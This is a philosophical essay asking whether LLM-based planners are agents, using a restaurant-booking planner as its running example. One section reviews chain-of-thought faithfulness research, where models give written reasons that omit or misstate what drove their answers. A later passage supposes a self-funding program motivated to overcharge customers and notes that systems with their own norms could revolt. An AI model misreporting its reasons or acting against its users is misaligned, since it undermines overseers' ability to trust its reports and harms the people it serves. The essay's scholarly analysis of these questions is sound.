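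Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose a different way to exclude systems whose apparent beliefs are really someone else's. They suggest that a system has beliefs and desires only if we can explain its behaviour without referring to anyone else's mental states about that behaviour. A puppet can behave in very complicated ways, but we don't credit it with beliefs, because we explain each movement by the puppeteer's thoughts about it. By this standard, they argue against List that companies don't have beliefs, since some employee has to think about each thing a company does.

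Anna's planner passes the test, because neither Anna nor any developer had thought about a 7.45 table at Trattoria Lucia. But the test is too strict. If Anna tells Ben to book exactly that table, her thoughts about his booking it are part of the explanation of what he does, yet he still has a mind. A better test would require that the explanation not bypass the system's own states. Ben passes this test because he has to understand and accept the order. Whether the planner passes depends on what happens inside it between the request and the booking.

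### Examining behaviour and architecture together

Wong proposes to settle such cases by combining two kinds of evidence. In the architectural approach, we start from systems that everyone accepts as agents, work out what internal organization makes them agents, and look for something similar elsewhere. This risks chauvinism, since agents could be built differently from anything we know. In the behavioural approach, we consider whether a system acts like an agent, or whether we need the intentional stance to make sense of it, but we may then attribute agency too widely. Wong also argues that if we found no plausible internal basis for a system's apparent agency, we would stop considering it an agent, however agent-like its behaviour.

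His example is ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In one experiment he cites, people who conversed with GPT-4 judged it to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people. He notes that researchers remained unconvinced that it was an agent, partly because it did poorly on ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to test abstract reasoning, and partly because nobody understood how its architecture produced its abilities. The first reason is now much weaker, because newer models, starting with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, have done much better on the original version of the test, but the second remains. We also can't tell from a high score on puzzles whether a planner's aims explain what it does.

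For Anna's planner, the behavioural part of Wong's proposal would mean varying the circumstances, for example by making Trattoria Lucia full or removing the price limit, and checking whether the planner adjusts sensibly. The architectural part would mean finding out what produces those adjustments. This is partly easy because anyone can read and change the scaffold's files. The obvious place to start is the plan the model writes.

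### Whether the written plan causes the action

The plan goes into the prompt for the next step, so it could affect what the model does. But it may have no effect, and the reasons written in it may not be the ones that led to the choice. The model may have chosen Trattoria Lucia because the restaurant's name appears often in its training data, and then written a note about the time.

Researchers have studied this problem in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before giving an answer. They call the reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues studied faithfulness by interfering with the reasoning of Claude models. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four such tests, which we could adapt to Anna's planner.

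| Test | What researchers change | Version for Anna's planner | Result if the text guides the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | They ask for an answer without the reasoning | Delete the plan and notes before the booking | The booking often changes |
| Added mistakes | They put an error into the reasoning | Change "7.45 suits" to "7.45 is too late" | The booking changes |
| Paraphrase | They reword the reasoning but keep its meaning | Rewrite the note in other words | The booking stays the same |
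| Filler | They replace the reasoning with meaningless text | Replace the notes with rows of dots | The booking often changes |

These tests show whether the written reasoning makes a difference, but a model could depend on that reasoning and still leave out something important. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested for omissions. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and added a cue such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". Models sometimes switched to the suggested answer, and Chua and Evans checked whether they acknowledged the cue's influence. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, acknowledged it much more reliably than any of the ordinary models in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chua and Evans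 warn that the questions were artificial and that admitting to a cue is only one aspect of faithfulness.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planting any cues. It asked models pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite answers. For Anna's planner, an equivalent pair would be "Is Da Marco closer to the station than Trattoria Lucia?" and "Is Trattoria Lucia closer to the station than Da Marco?" Unless the distances are equal, one answer has to be yes. Models sometimes answered no to both questions and wrote a plausible argument each time. A single pair like this could be an ordinary mistake, but a consistent lean towards one answer suggests an influence that is absent from the arguments. Reasoning models did better here too, but were still not entirely faithful.

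*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, proposes a test that comes closer to what Davidson's account requires. The test is to find the factors that a model's reasoning presents as decisive, change them in the prompt, and check whether the model's answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the planner's note gives the time as the reason for choosing Trattoria Lucia over Da Marco, we could rerun the step with a table at Da Marco at exactly 7.30. The planner should then book Da Marco. If it still chooses Trattoria Lucia, the note did not give the real reason, or not all of it. The paper also proposes using such checks in training, which could make a model's stated reasons more accurate.

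None of these results establishes premise 3. People also give sincere but mistaken explanations of their choices, and we conclude that they misjudged their reasons, not that they had none. If Anna says she chose Trattoria Lucia for its location when a friend's praise persuaded her, a belief and a desire still explain her choice. An unfaithful note shows only that the note omits what moved the model. That could be an unacknowledged belief-like state, or it could be a statistical habit too crude to be called one.

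The results do damage the attempt to refute premise 3 by pointing to written sentences. If a stored plan doesn't control what a planner does, it fails Fodor's condition that a belief or desire must affect behaviour in the right way. The results also weaken a practical argument in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, which relies on language agents storing their goals in a form people can read. Reading a stored goal reveals what a planner will pursue only if that goal guides the planner.

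But the experiments tested models on questions they could answer without writing anything down. A planner, by contrast, can get information about which tables are free on Friday only from the results that the scaffold puts into its prompt, so that text almost certainly influences the booking. Its explanations of why one table is better than another are much closer to the reasoning in the experiments. We therefore have better reason to credit Anna's planner with something like a belief that Trattoria Lucia has a table at 7.45 than to accept its account of why it chose that table.

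## Whether an agent must have goals and norms of its own

A bacterium has no beliefs, and nobody would ask it for its reasons, but it will starve if it doesn't find sugar. Anna's planner may have something like a belief that a table is free at 7.45, but nothing happens to the planner if the dinner falls through. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think having something to lose matters more to agency than having beliefs and desires, so they count the bacterium as an agent but not the planner.

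### Three conditions taken from living things

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde reviewed definitions of "agent" from AI, robotics and biology to find what the definitions had in common. They concluded that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. From this they derived three conditions that they consider necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros apply the same conditions to language models.

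The first requirement is individuality, which means that a system must be the product of its own activity. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A bacterium's chemical reactions build the membrane that holds them together, and the membrane allows the reactions to continue, so the bacterium is a single thing whether or not anyone treats it as one.

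Normativity requires a system to generate its own norms or goals. A bacterium's norms come from the conditions it needs to survive, so when it swims away from food it fails, and the failure is bad for the bacterium regardless of what a biologist thinks. A planet's motion under gravity involves no such norm, because the planet cannot fail to obey gravity.

Interactional asymmetry requires a system to be the source of its exchanges with the environment. The system doesn't have to supply the energy, since a gliding bird uses the wind's. A person who dives off a cliff falls in almost the same way as one who slips, but the diver brought the fall about. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for a system that changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other.

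A system can satisfy two conditions and fail the third. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her tremors, but the tremors serve no norm of hers. A kitten needs warmth, but when its mother warms it, the mother is acting, not the kitten.

| | Bacterium swimming toward sugar | Thermostat | Anna's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Yes. It builds and repairs itself. | No. A manufacturer assembled it, and heating a room doesn't maintain it. | No. People maintain the model and scaffold, and booking a table doesn't. |
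| Normativity | Yes. It needs sugar to survive. | No. The householder picks the temperature and feels the cold. | No. Anna sets the goal, and she goes without dinner if it fails. |
| Interactional asymmetry | Yes. It adjusts its movements to its needs. | In part. It switches the heating, but by a fixed rule. | In part. It waits for a request, but its own output then shapes later steps. |

The entries for the thermostat extend Barandiaran and colleagues' argument about clocks and robots, which they think are single things only because a designer or observer treats them as such. The planner gets the same three results as the thermostat. The conditions identify something that living things have and these two systems lack, but they do little to explain why people are tempted to call the planner an agent and not the thermostat.

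### What tools and memory change

Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard even to identify the individual in ChatGPT. It could be the text in process, the fixed operations that transform it, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it is processing. They deny that the model has norms because its existence is never at risk and because the measure of error that guides its training lies outside its own operations. They add that a model can often find a mistake in its answer when asked, but doesn't do so unprompted. As for asymmetry, the model is reactive. A prompt starts it, and it produces its output much as a ball rolls downhill.

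The March 2026 version of their paper, whose examples run to mid-2025, also considers language models extended with memory, planning, self-checking, tools and other models. These additions affect the third condition because they let a system partly change the conditions that shape its next steps. Anna's planner did this when it wrote that neither time at Da Marco suited her, and that note influenced its next search. But they don't make the system maintain itself or give it norms, so Barandiaran and Almendros still deny that it is an agent.

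The stored notes have been compared to those of the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself photographs and written instructions. His notes help him regain agency. But he was already a living person with aims of his own, so the comparison doesn't show that notes could create agency where there was none.

Barandiaran and Almendros also mention poor scores on tests of agent-like work and the way small errors accumulate over a long task. METR's measurements show that planners have since become much better at long tasks, but this doesn't affect the main argument. A planner could book dinners without error for years and still not meet the first two conditions. The remark about unnoticed mistakes is easier to challenge, because a planner might check a confirmation page and correct a wrong date without being asked. Barandiaran and Almendros can reply that developers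 trained it to do so, but that reply implies that a planner's failure to notice mistakes was never good evidence that it lacked norms.

### What is "up to" a planner

The philosopher Helen Steward starts from animals instead of cells. She defines agents as "entities that things can be up to". Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, explains that for Steward an agent settles matters that could have gone otherwise. A cat can settle when to eat, how fast, and which way to walk to the bowl, though not whether it needs food. An agent must at least settle how it does things. Steward doubts that people could build an agent but doesn't rule it out.

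Anna's planner appears to settle how to find her a dinner. The randomness in a language model's output doesn't by itself show that the planner settles anything, since dice are random too and nothing is up to them.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, turn Steward's idea into a model that doesn't require life or consciousness. They want an agent's actions to be authentic, by which they mean that the actions depend on what this particular individual has experienced and learned. Three factors influence what is up to it:

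- its accessible history, which is what it has learned and achieved so far
- its adaptive repertoire, which is the set of ways it can act, including new ones it picks up
- its external environment

Each action changes these factors, which then influence the next action. An agent must also be able to form new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to open food with a stone may start trying to crack open other objects.

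This model does not count the bacterium as an agent, although the bacterium is the paradigm case of agency on the other account. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but react in ways typical of their kind rather than ways learned from individual experience.

The language-model systems of 2024 also fall short, though by different amounts. Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4, designed and ran real chemistry experiments. It could search the web, read technical documents, run code and control laboratory equipment, but it couldn't add to these four abilities, and its memory reset after each experiment. Smallville's characters did accumulate histories that changed their plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a case for calling them genuine agents within the simulation, although the researchers who built Smallville claimed only that the characters'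 behaviour was believable. The characters could do nothing outside the simulation, and even inside it they sometimes retrieved the wrong memory.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest combining Smallville's memory with Coscientist's access to the real world, and letting the system make new tools. They see a first step toward making tools in Voyager, a program that plays the video game Minecraft and combines old skills into new ones.

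A planner in 2026 can have each of these features separately. Even AutoGPT could save files and run programs, so it could keep a diary and build up a set of tools. One agent reportedly extended its own abilities by downloading voice software to telephone a restaurant. But there is little evidence that planners in ordinary use combine all the features over months, and it is harder to say what would count as a new goal.

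Suppose Anna's planner keeps notes on her dinners, finds that her guests are usually late, and starts looking for restaurants that hold tables for longer. This aim is new, but it still serves Anna's original one. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil could require a new goal that doesn't serve the old ones, but that would be stricter than their treatment of animals. Another of their examples is an octopus that may start seeking out fish to hunt with after learning that this helps it catch prey. If the octopus qualifies, a planner with such notes probably should too.

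### Values that somebody else imposed

Formosa and colleagues distinguish basic agency from autonomy, which they treat as a spectrum. A self-driving car that finds its own route has a basic machine autonomy that a remote-controlled car lacks. At the other end, a fully autonomous person acts on values that are genuinely her own, can examine and revise those values, and has worthwhile options. Formosa and colleagues place current AI systems near the self-driving car because training imposes values that the systems cannot criticize. They liken these systems to people whose upbringing was severely oppressive.

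The comparison supports the conclusion about autonomy but not the denial of agency. A woman whose parents taught her that she must always obey her husband may not be fully autonomous, but she is still an agent when she cooks his dinner.

Formosa and colleagues need a different basis for their case against basic agency, and they rest it partly on the claim that language models are static after training and don't learn from what happens to them. This is true of a model whose internal settings stay fixed while it runs, but less clearly true of a planner that consults its notes on last month's dinners. They leave open that future systems could have basic agency without being conscious, so they object to present designs and not to artificial agents as such.

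### Whether evolution sets an animal's goals

Living things don't choose their basic goals any more than language models do. Training gave the language model its tendency to follow instructions, just as natural selection gave the bacterium its tendency to seek sugar. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that a designer sets the first goals of every autonomous system, "whether this is a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature".

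This comparison defeats one of Barandiaran and Almendros's arguments. The measure of error used in training lies outside the model's operations, but natural selection lies outside the bacterium's too. Selection works on populations over many generations, and no bacterium has to represent it or respond to it. If a norm that originated outside a system could not be the system's own, bacteria would have no norms of their own.

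Their better argument is that the planner's norms still depend on what people want. Sugar would be good for a bacterium even if the bacterium had come together by chance yesterday, because it would still need sugar to survive. But if people stopped wanting dinners, no restaurant booking would be better than another for the planner.

Many human goals don't serve survival, and a hunger striker's goal works against it. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that people maintain more than their bodies. A person is also a network of habits and commitments that her actions sustain, and her norms can come from that network. For example, one of them struggles to get a sentence about GPT right because he identifies as a philosopher. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) traces the development from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

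The reply makes the account more plausible for people, but it also makes machines harder to exclude. If norms can come from habits, a planner with years of notes on how it does things might come to have norms too. The strongest objection is that human habits change the person who has them, whereas a run doesn't change the language model itself. A run can change the planner's notes, but an engineer could move those to another model in a minute.

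Training also differs from evolution because developers have purposes for a model, while natural selection has none. But being shaped for someone else's purposes does not rule out agency. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd, and a shepherd's purposes determine whether a dog has herded well. The dog is still plainly an agent, and it also wants food, company and a warm place to sleep, whatever the shepherd wants. Leaving aside planners that depart from their instructions, Anna's planner has no comparable goals of its own between errands. This suggests that Boyd would do better to argue that a planner differs from an animal in having only the goals people gave it, rather than in having goals that people influenced.

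### A program that maintains its own servers

Suppose an engineer gives a copy of the planner a bank account. It books dinners for strangers for a fee, uses the money to rent its servers, and moves to a cheaper host when prices rise. The host deletes it if it can't pay.

This program comes close to meeting the 2009 conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues' detailed definition describes an agent as a network of processes in which each depends on another, supports another, and would run down in isolation. Here the bookings pay for the computing, and the computing makes the bookings possible. Relying on power stations it didn't build doesn't exclude the program, since a bacterium also relies on sugar it didn't make. Its lack of a metabolism doesn't exclude it either, because Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary.

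One doubt is that the program keeps itself running but doesn't produce itself. A bacterium makes its own components and dies if it stops for long. Someone could restart the model from a copy that had sat on a disk for years, so much less is at risk when the program stops.

A second doubt is whether the whole system does the regulating. Barandiaran and colleagues think it must, because a part that follows a fixed norm of its own acts on the rest like an outside constraint. A timer that pays the rent on the first of each month would be such a part. A program that took on more work, wrote shorter prompts and put off costly searches when money was low would be a better candidate for regulation by the whole system.

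An elaborate enough version might therefore qualify as an agent, at least on the 2009 definition. But it could choose between Da Marco and Trattoria Lucia in the same way Anna's planner does, so if only one of the two systems is an agent, the difference has nothing to do with how they make bookings. Barandiaran and colleagues can accept this, since they are asking what kind of system it is. Whether the planner really chose the restaurant is a different question, and the rent doesn't help to answer it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would also give the rent little weight, because they distinguish keeping oneself going from acting authentically.

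A program that had to maintain itself by earning money would also have a reason to overcharge its customers. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a system able to create its own norms could still accept commands, but could also revolt. They suggest that present language models' inability to create their own norms may be a safety feature.

### Whether there is room for a secondary sense

Barandiaran and Almendros prefer to say that machines carry out operations and people perform actions, with "task" covering both. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton". They deny that language models have autonomous agency in a demanding sense, but allow that models with suitable extensions may already qualify as "autonomous agents" if the term just means automatic systems that handle a series of tasks efficiently.

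They also say that a language model's output is "purpose-structured", because the model learned from texts that people wrote for a purpose. They trace this borrowed purpose from the writers to the model, and then through the model's reasoning to its later output. If "agent" applies to a planner because people's purposes have passed to it in this way, the word is used in a secondary sense but not mistakenly.

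In their 2009 argument for individuality, Barandiaran and colleagues say that if a thing were an individual only because an observer treated it as one, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This shows only that some agents must have an identity of their own, not that all must. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who distinguishes an identity that a living thing owns from one that people lend to an artifact. A planner whose identity and goals are both lent by people is close to what Boyd means by a secondary agent.

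Van Lier proposes a different secondary sense, in which a language model is an agent only as a dependent part of a larger, collaborative agent that includes its user, who supervises it. This is an analogy of attribution, and it fits someone revising a text with ChatGPT better than it fits Anna, who typed one request and read one message at the end.

Formosa and colleagues take the most restrictive view. They call the apparent agency of current systems an illusion or mimicry, which would make "agent" a metaphor at best. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil put the word in quotation marks when they use it in the engineers' sense, and insist that having agency is categorically different from having agent-like qualities. Boyd can accept this distinction, since he doesn't think a secondary agent is merely a weak primary one.

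These accounts make it harder for him to defend the human being as the primary case. If having norms of its own is enough to make something an agent in the primary sense, a bacterium qualifies, while a planner that can do days of skilled work is an agent only in a secondary sense. Human agency would then be primary only in that we first learn what agency is from the human case.

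## Agency as a matter of function or degree

Several philosophers and computer scientists define agency by what a system does, regardless of what it is made of or who built it. On their definitions, a single sense of "agent" could cover the bacterium, Anna and her planner. They disagree about how much a system has to do to qualify. Some set no threshold and instead measure how much agency a system has in various respects.

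### Floridi and Sanders on interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed an influential definition of an agent in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They wanted to be able to call a machine an agent without first settling whether it has a mind. An agent in their sense is interactive, meaning that it and its environment can act on each other. It is also autonomous, in the modest sense that it can change its state without an outside stimulus causing it to. And it is adaptable, meaning that its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

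Whether something meets these conditions depends on which of its features we observe. Floridi and Sanders call a chosen set of observable features a level of abstraction. A person who sees only the moves of a game-playing program may find that its play changes with experience, so the program is adaptable at that level. It is not adaptable at the level of a programmer who reads the code and finds a fixed procedure for updating some numbers.

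Anna's planner is interactive, since web pages affect it and it affects the restaurant's list of reservations. It is autonomous in the modest sense that each step leads to the next without further instructions from her. Its adaptability is less clear. If the scaffold keeps notes on past dinners, and the planner starts avoiding restaurants that gave her table away, Anna sees that the program now chooses differently, while an engineer who examines the model finds its settings unchanged.

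Floridi and Sanders can deny that this makes agency arbitrary, because our purpose determines which level of abstraction is appropriate. But people have different purposes when they ask about planners. An engineer looking for a bug needs the code, while Anna, deciding whether to trust the program with her mother's birthday, needs its record. They could reach opposite answers about whether the program is an agent without either being mistaken.

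In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), Floridi argued that language models can act successfully without being intelligent. A person has to understand a request to answer it well, but a model can produce a good answer by statistical means. Floridi could therefore accept much of what Hattiangadi says about language models and still call them agents, so they would disagree mainly about the word "agent".

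Van Lier objects that Floridi's account counts too many things as agents. An ordinary spam filter, for example, plausibly meets all three conditions, since it sorts incoming mail, updates itself overnight, and changes its rules when the user moves a message out of the junk folder. Floridi could accept the filter as a very simple agent without contradicting himself. But then calling a planner an agent would not explain why planners seem so different from spam filters.

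### Whether a system would act differently in a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test: an agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule that determines what it does given what it observes, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it would sit there just the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit passes, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

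Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are therefore:

Heading right: (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

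Heading left: (0.25 × 0.9) + (0.75 × 0.1) = 0.30

If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that has had time to learn this will head left. If they instead keep the cheese mostly on the right but make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, it should also head left, so that it ends up on the right. A mouse that adapts in these ways is an agent.

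Kenton and colleagues use similar experiments to find out what an agent values for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop responding to changes in the ice, because the ice mattered only as part of the route to the cheese. We could test in the same way whether the goal of Anna's planner is a table or a confirmation number, by telling it that the restaurant's website now issues numbers without reserving anything. If its goal is a table, it should look for another way to book.

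A thermostat fails the test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say much the same about programs that learn from rewards. Such a program's policy generally stays fixed once training ends, but the training process would have produced a different policy for a different world. They conclude that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This is close to Boyd's view of planners, although Kenton and colleagues reach it without giving "agent" a secondary sense.

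Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people usually adapt when suitably informed. A planner can take in information too, so it need not fail their test as the thermostat does, even though its model also stays fixed after training. Suppose Trattoria Lucia redesigns its booking page so that the "Reserve" button only adds a customer to the waiting list, while "Hold" secures a table, and a line at the top explains this. A competent planner would press "Hold" without retraining, as Anna would.

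One objection is that the planner's policy hasn't changed, because the same model has received a different prompt. But a similar description may fit Anna if her brain follows fixed laws of learning. A more serious problem is that a small repair would let the thermostat meet the definition. An engineer could add the rule "if the room gets colder while the heater is on, reverse the switch", and the thermostat would then adapt to the rewired heater, though not to one that had started to leak gas. A planner can adapt to many changes that nobody listed in advance, and Anna can adapt to more. So although the definition looks like a yes-or-no test, anyone who applies it has to say which changes matter, and the range of changes a system can handle is a matter of degree.

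The definition does help locate the agent within a planner. An engineer might swap two tools, so that the command to book a table cancelled a booking instead, and explain the swap in the prompt. The model could then change its command, but the scaffold would run whatever command it received. The model adapts and the scaffold doesn't, though the planner as a whole also adapts. Kenton and colleagues discuss a program in which one component chooses actions on the advice of another that predicts rewards. They find two agents when they model it in detail and one when they model it more coarsely. So under this definition, too, what counts as an agent can depend on the level of description.

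Their proof that such experiments identify the right agents assumes, among other things, that every agent makes the best available choice in every situation. No planner or person does this, so a real experiment can provide evidence of agency but cannot prove it.

### Dung's five dimensions

A graded account makes the differences of degree explicit. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, rates a system on five dimensions:

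- **Goal-directedness.** At the minimal level, a system seeks out or maintains certain states in many different situations, so that we can predict its behaviour better by ascribing goals to it. Bacteria do this, but pocket calculators don't. At a high level, the system chooses actions by combining what it represents about their outcomes with how much it values those outcomes.
- **Autonomy.** A minimally autonomous system can start acting without a prompt. A highly autonomous one also learns much of its behaviour and can develop goals that its designer didn't intend.
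- **Efficacy.** The system affects the world without somebody else having to act on its output.
- **Planning.** The system makes decisions that depend on one another over time, and has learned that one outcome can be useful for reaching another.
- **Intentionality.** The system acts for reasons. Dung proposes that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, then endorse or revise them, is enough for this. He leaves open whether there are less demanding ways to qualify.

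Agency requires at least minimal goal-directedness. A robot that moved entirely at random could start by itself and knock things over, but it would not be an agent. None of the dimensions presupposes consciousness.

Dung rates ordinary chatbots on some of these dimensions. The other ratings in the table come from applying his criteria to reports about AutoGPT and about planners in 2026.

| | Chatbot without tools | AutoGPT in 2023 | Planner in 2026 |
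|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal. Ascribing the goal of accurate text prediction helps us predict it. | Minimal. It tried another search engine when Google gave poor results, but often strayed from its task. | At least minimal. It can pursue a task through many obstacles, but this doesn't show that it weighs the value of outcomes. |
| Autonomy | None. It waits for a prompt. | Borderline. A user had to start it, but it then prompted itself. | Minimal if it runs continuously and starts tasks unasked. Borderline if, like Anna's, it waits for a request. |
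| Efficacy | None. It only produces text, and a person has to act on it. | Low. It could run programs and fill in forms, but needed supervision. | Low to moderate. It can do much more online, but OpenAI's coding agents still needed help with over half of tasks that would take a human two to four hours. |
| Planning | Minimal at most. It carries nothing from one conversation to the next. | Minimal. It wrote and revised task lists, but lost track of earlier steps. | Well above minimal. The best systems complete some tasks that would take a skilled human many hours. |
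| Intentionality | Not shown. Fluent explanations don't establish that it has beliefs or reflects on its reasons. | Not shown. Its stored sentences may have worked like beliefs, but there is no good evidence that it reflected on its reasons. | Not shown. It can write out and revise its reasons, but these aren't always the reasons that produced its choice. |

The rating for planning in 2026 is less secure than it might seem from METR's numbers, because a system could complete a long task by reacting sensibly at each step without planning far ahead. But planning usually helps with long tasks, so success at them is still some evidence of planning.

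A test that psychologists use on animals could improve the rating for goal-directedness. In an outcome devaluation experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and researchers then make the food unappealing. The rat presses less if it had been pressing because it valued the food, but keeps pressing if it had merely formed a habit. For Anna's planner, researchers could add a message halfway through the run saying that her guests have already eaten. A planner that considers the value of outcomes should stop and check with her before booking.

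Dung also explains what it means to say that one system is simply more of an agent than another. If the scores of systems A and B on dimension *i* are *aᵢ* and *bᵢ*, then A is more of an agent when:

*aᵢ* ≥ *bᵢ* on all five dimensions, and *aᵢ* > *bᵢ* on at least one

A 2026 planner is more of an agent than AutoGPT, and AutoGPT is more of an agent than the chatbot, if the three are equal on intentionality. But we can't rank a planner and a cat this way, because the cat does things without being asked, while the planner can manage longer tasks.

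A low score doesn't make something an agent in a secondary sense. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency because they lack efficacy. They would score below AutoGPT on efficacy, yet nobody would conclude that "agent" means something different when applied to them.

His account can't settle whether planners are agents. He assumes that artificial systems could be agents, because an account that excluded them couldn't describe how they differ in agency. That is a reasonable way to set up a comparison, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a system without beliefs and desires is only a very capable machine, however high it scores on the other dimensions.

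### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile for governance

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, dimensions chosen to help regulators and developers. The autonomy scale, adapted from one for self-driving cars, runs from complete dependence on a principal to working without any oversight. Efficacy combines how much control a system has with how consequential its environment is. Goal complexity runs from having no goal, through pursuing many subgoals, to generating new goals without limit. Generality measures the range of tasks a system can do.

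They scored four systems, including AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and a driverless Waymo car:

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Regulators could use the autonomy score to decide how closely to monitor a system, and the efficacy score to decide how strict its safety requirements should be. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check whether the system is doing what people want. Generality helps determine whether rules for one sector are enough. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also stress that a system's profile can change when developers add tools or deploy the same model in a new setting.

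Dung would give ChatGPT-3.5 nothing for efficacy, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it a 2 because they count its influence on the people who read its answers. This makes sense for their purpose, since bad medical advice can do harm even if a person has to act on it. They also leave out acting for reasons, and explicitly don't require an AI agent to have mental states like ours. A regulator may be able to limit how much money a planner can spend without knowing whether it has beliefs.

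Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale, however, fits planners poorly. It distinguishes simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, in which a system affects the world only through people. A planner that transfers money or breaks into a company's servers needs no human intermediary and handles no physical object. They say that Claude acts mainly in a mediated environment but can affect the world more directly through computer operations. A separate category for such operations would be clearer, because planners do most of their work through them.

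Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* describes agency along eight dimensions and gives another reason to prefer profiles to a yes-or-no answer. A system that recommends videos to keep people watching, for example, scores highly on pursuing a goal but very poorly on having a body and reflecting on its reasons. Crook argues that people recognize agents largely by visible features such as bodies and self-propelled movement, but that the abilities to learn, adapt and pursue goals also make an agent hard to deal with. We may therefore fail to notice that a system is working against us. Because we rely so much on visible features, our reluctance to call a bodiless planner an agent is weak evidence that it isn't one.

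### Separating agency from agents

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025; University of Michigan working paper, updated July 2026) uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process. Anna is still an agent when asleep, although she isn't exercising agency. On this usage, her planner could also be an agent between errands.

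The distinction is useful when it is hard to say where an agent begins and ends. Chai and Railton point out that the agent driving an autonomous car isn't wholly in the car, because part of the program runs in the cloud. AutoGPT, which often divided its work between two models, is a similar case. We can treat one of its tasks as a single process of agency and then ask which components made it possible.

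Chai and Railton list seven capacities, including representing the environment, forming expectations and learning from mistakes. They see little reason to deny that a sponge larva or a robotic vacuum cleaner is an agent, as long as we keep its limitations in mind. They also describe a more capable program, whose errand is almost the same as Anna's. When a user asks for a cinema ticket, the program checks the listings and reviews, considers the user's tastes and buys the ticket.

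Chai and Railton also note that people still set most of the end goals of such systems. For Boyd, this helps make a planner's agency secondary. But Chai and Railton say receiving goals from outside isn't part of the general idea of agency, since natural agents also form and change their end goals. They treat it as a limitation of current systems that could change without changing the sense of "agent".

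### How to tell a graded term from an analogical one

A graded account treats "agent" like "tall", which has the same sense for a child and a tower. We can measure both on one scale and say that the tower is taller, although agency may need several scales. An analogical term such as "healthy" changes sense between its uses, so we can't meaningfully compare things across those uses.

A common scale isn't enough to show that a word has one sense, because we also have to know that the scale measures the same property in each case. A vet could mark both dogs and dog food out of ten for health, and a ten would mean something different for each. Comparing Anna with her planner seems to make sense, since a planner could turn out to be better than she is at some of METR's tasks, but that isn't enough to show that both are agents in the same sense.

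Researchers could test this by adapting the experiments of Kenton and colleagues. Without seeing Anna's request, they could vary the prices, the free tables and the effects of each button, and observe how the planner responded. If they could work out that it was after a table for four at about 7.30 for no more than $50 a head, as they might with a cat after a bird, they could identify its goal without mentioning the person who set it. That would support the view that "pursues a goal" has the same sense when applied to the planner, the cat and Anna. If several goals fitted the results equally well and only Anna's request could decide between them, the researchers would be attributing her goal to the program. "Agent" would then look more like an analogical term.

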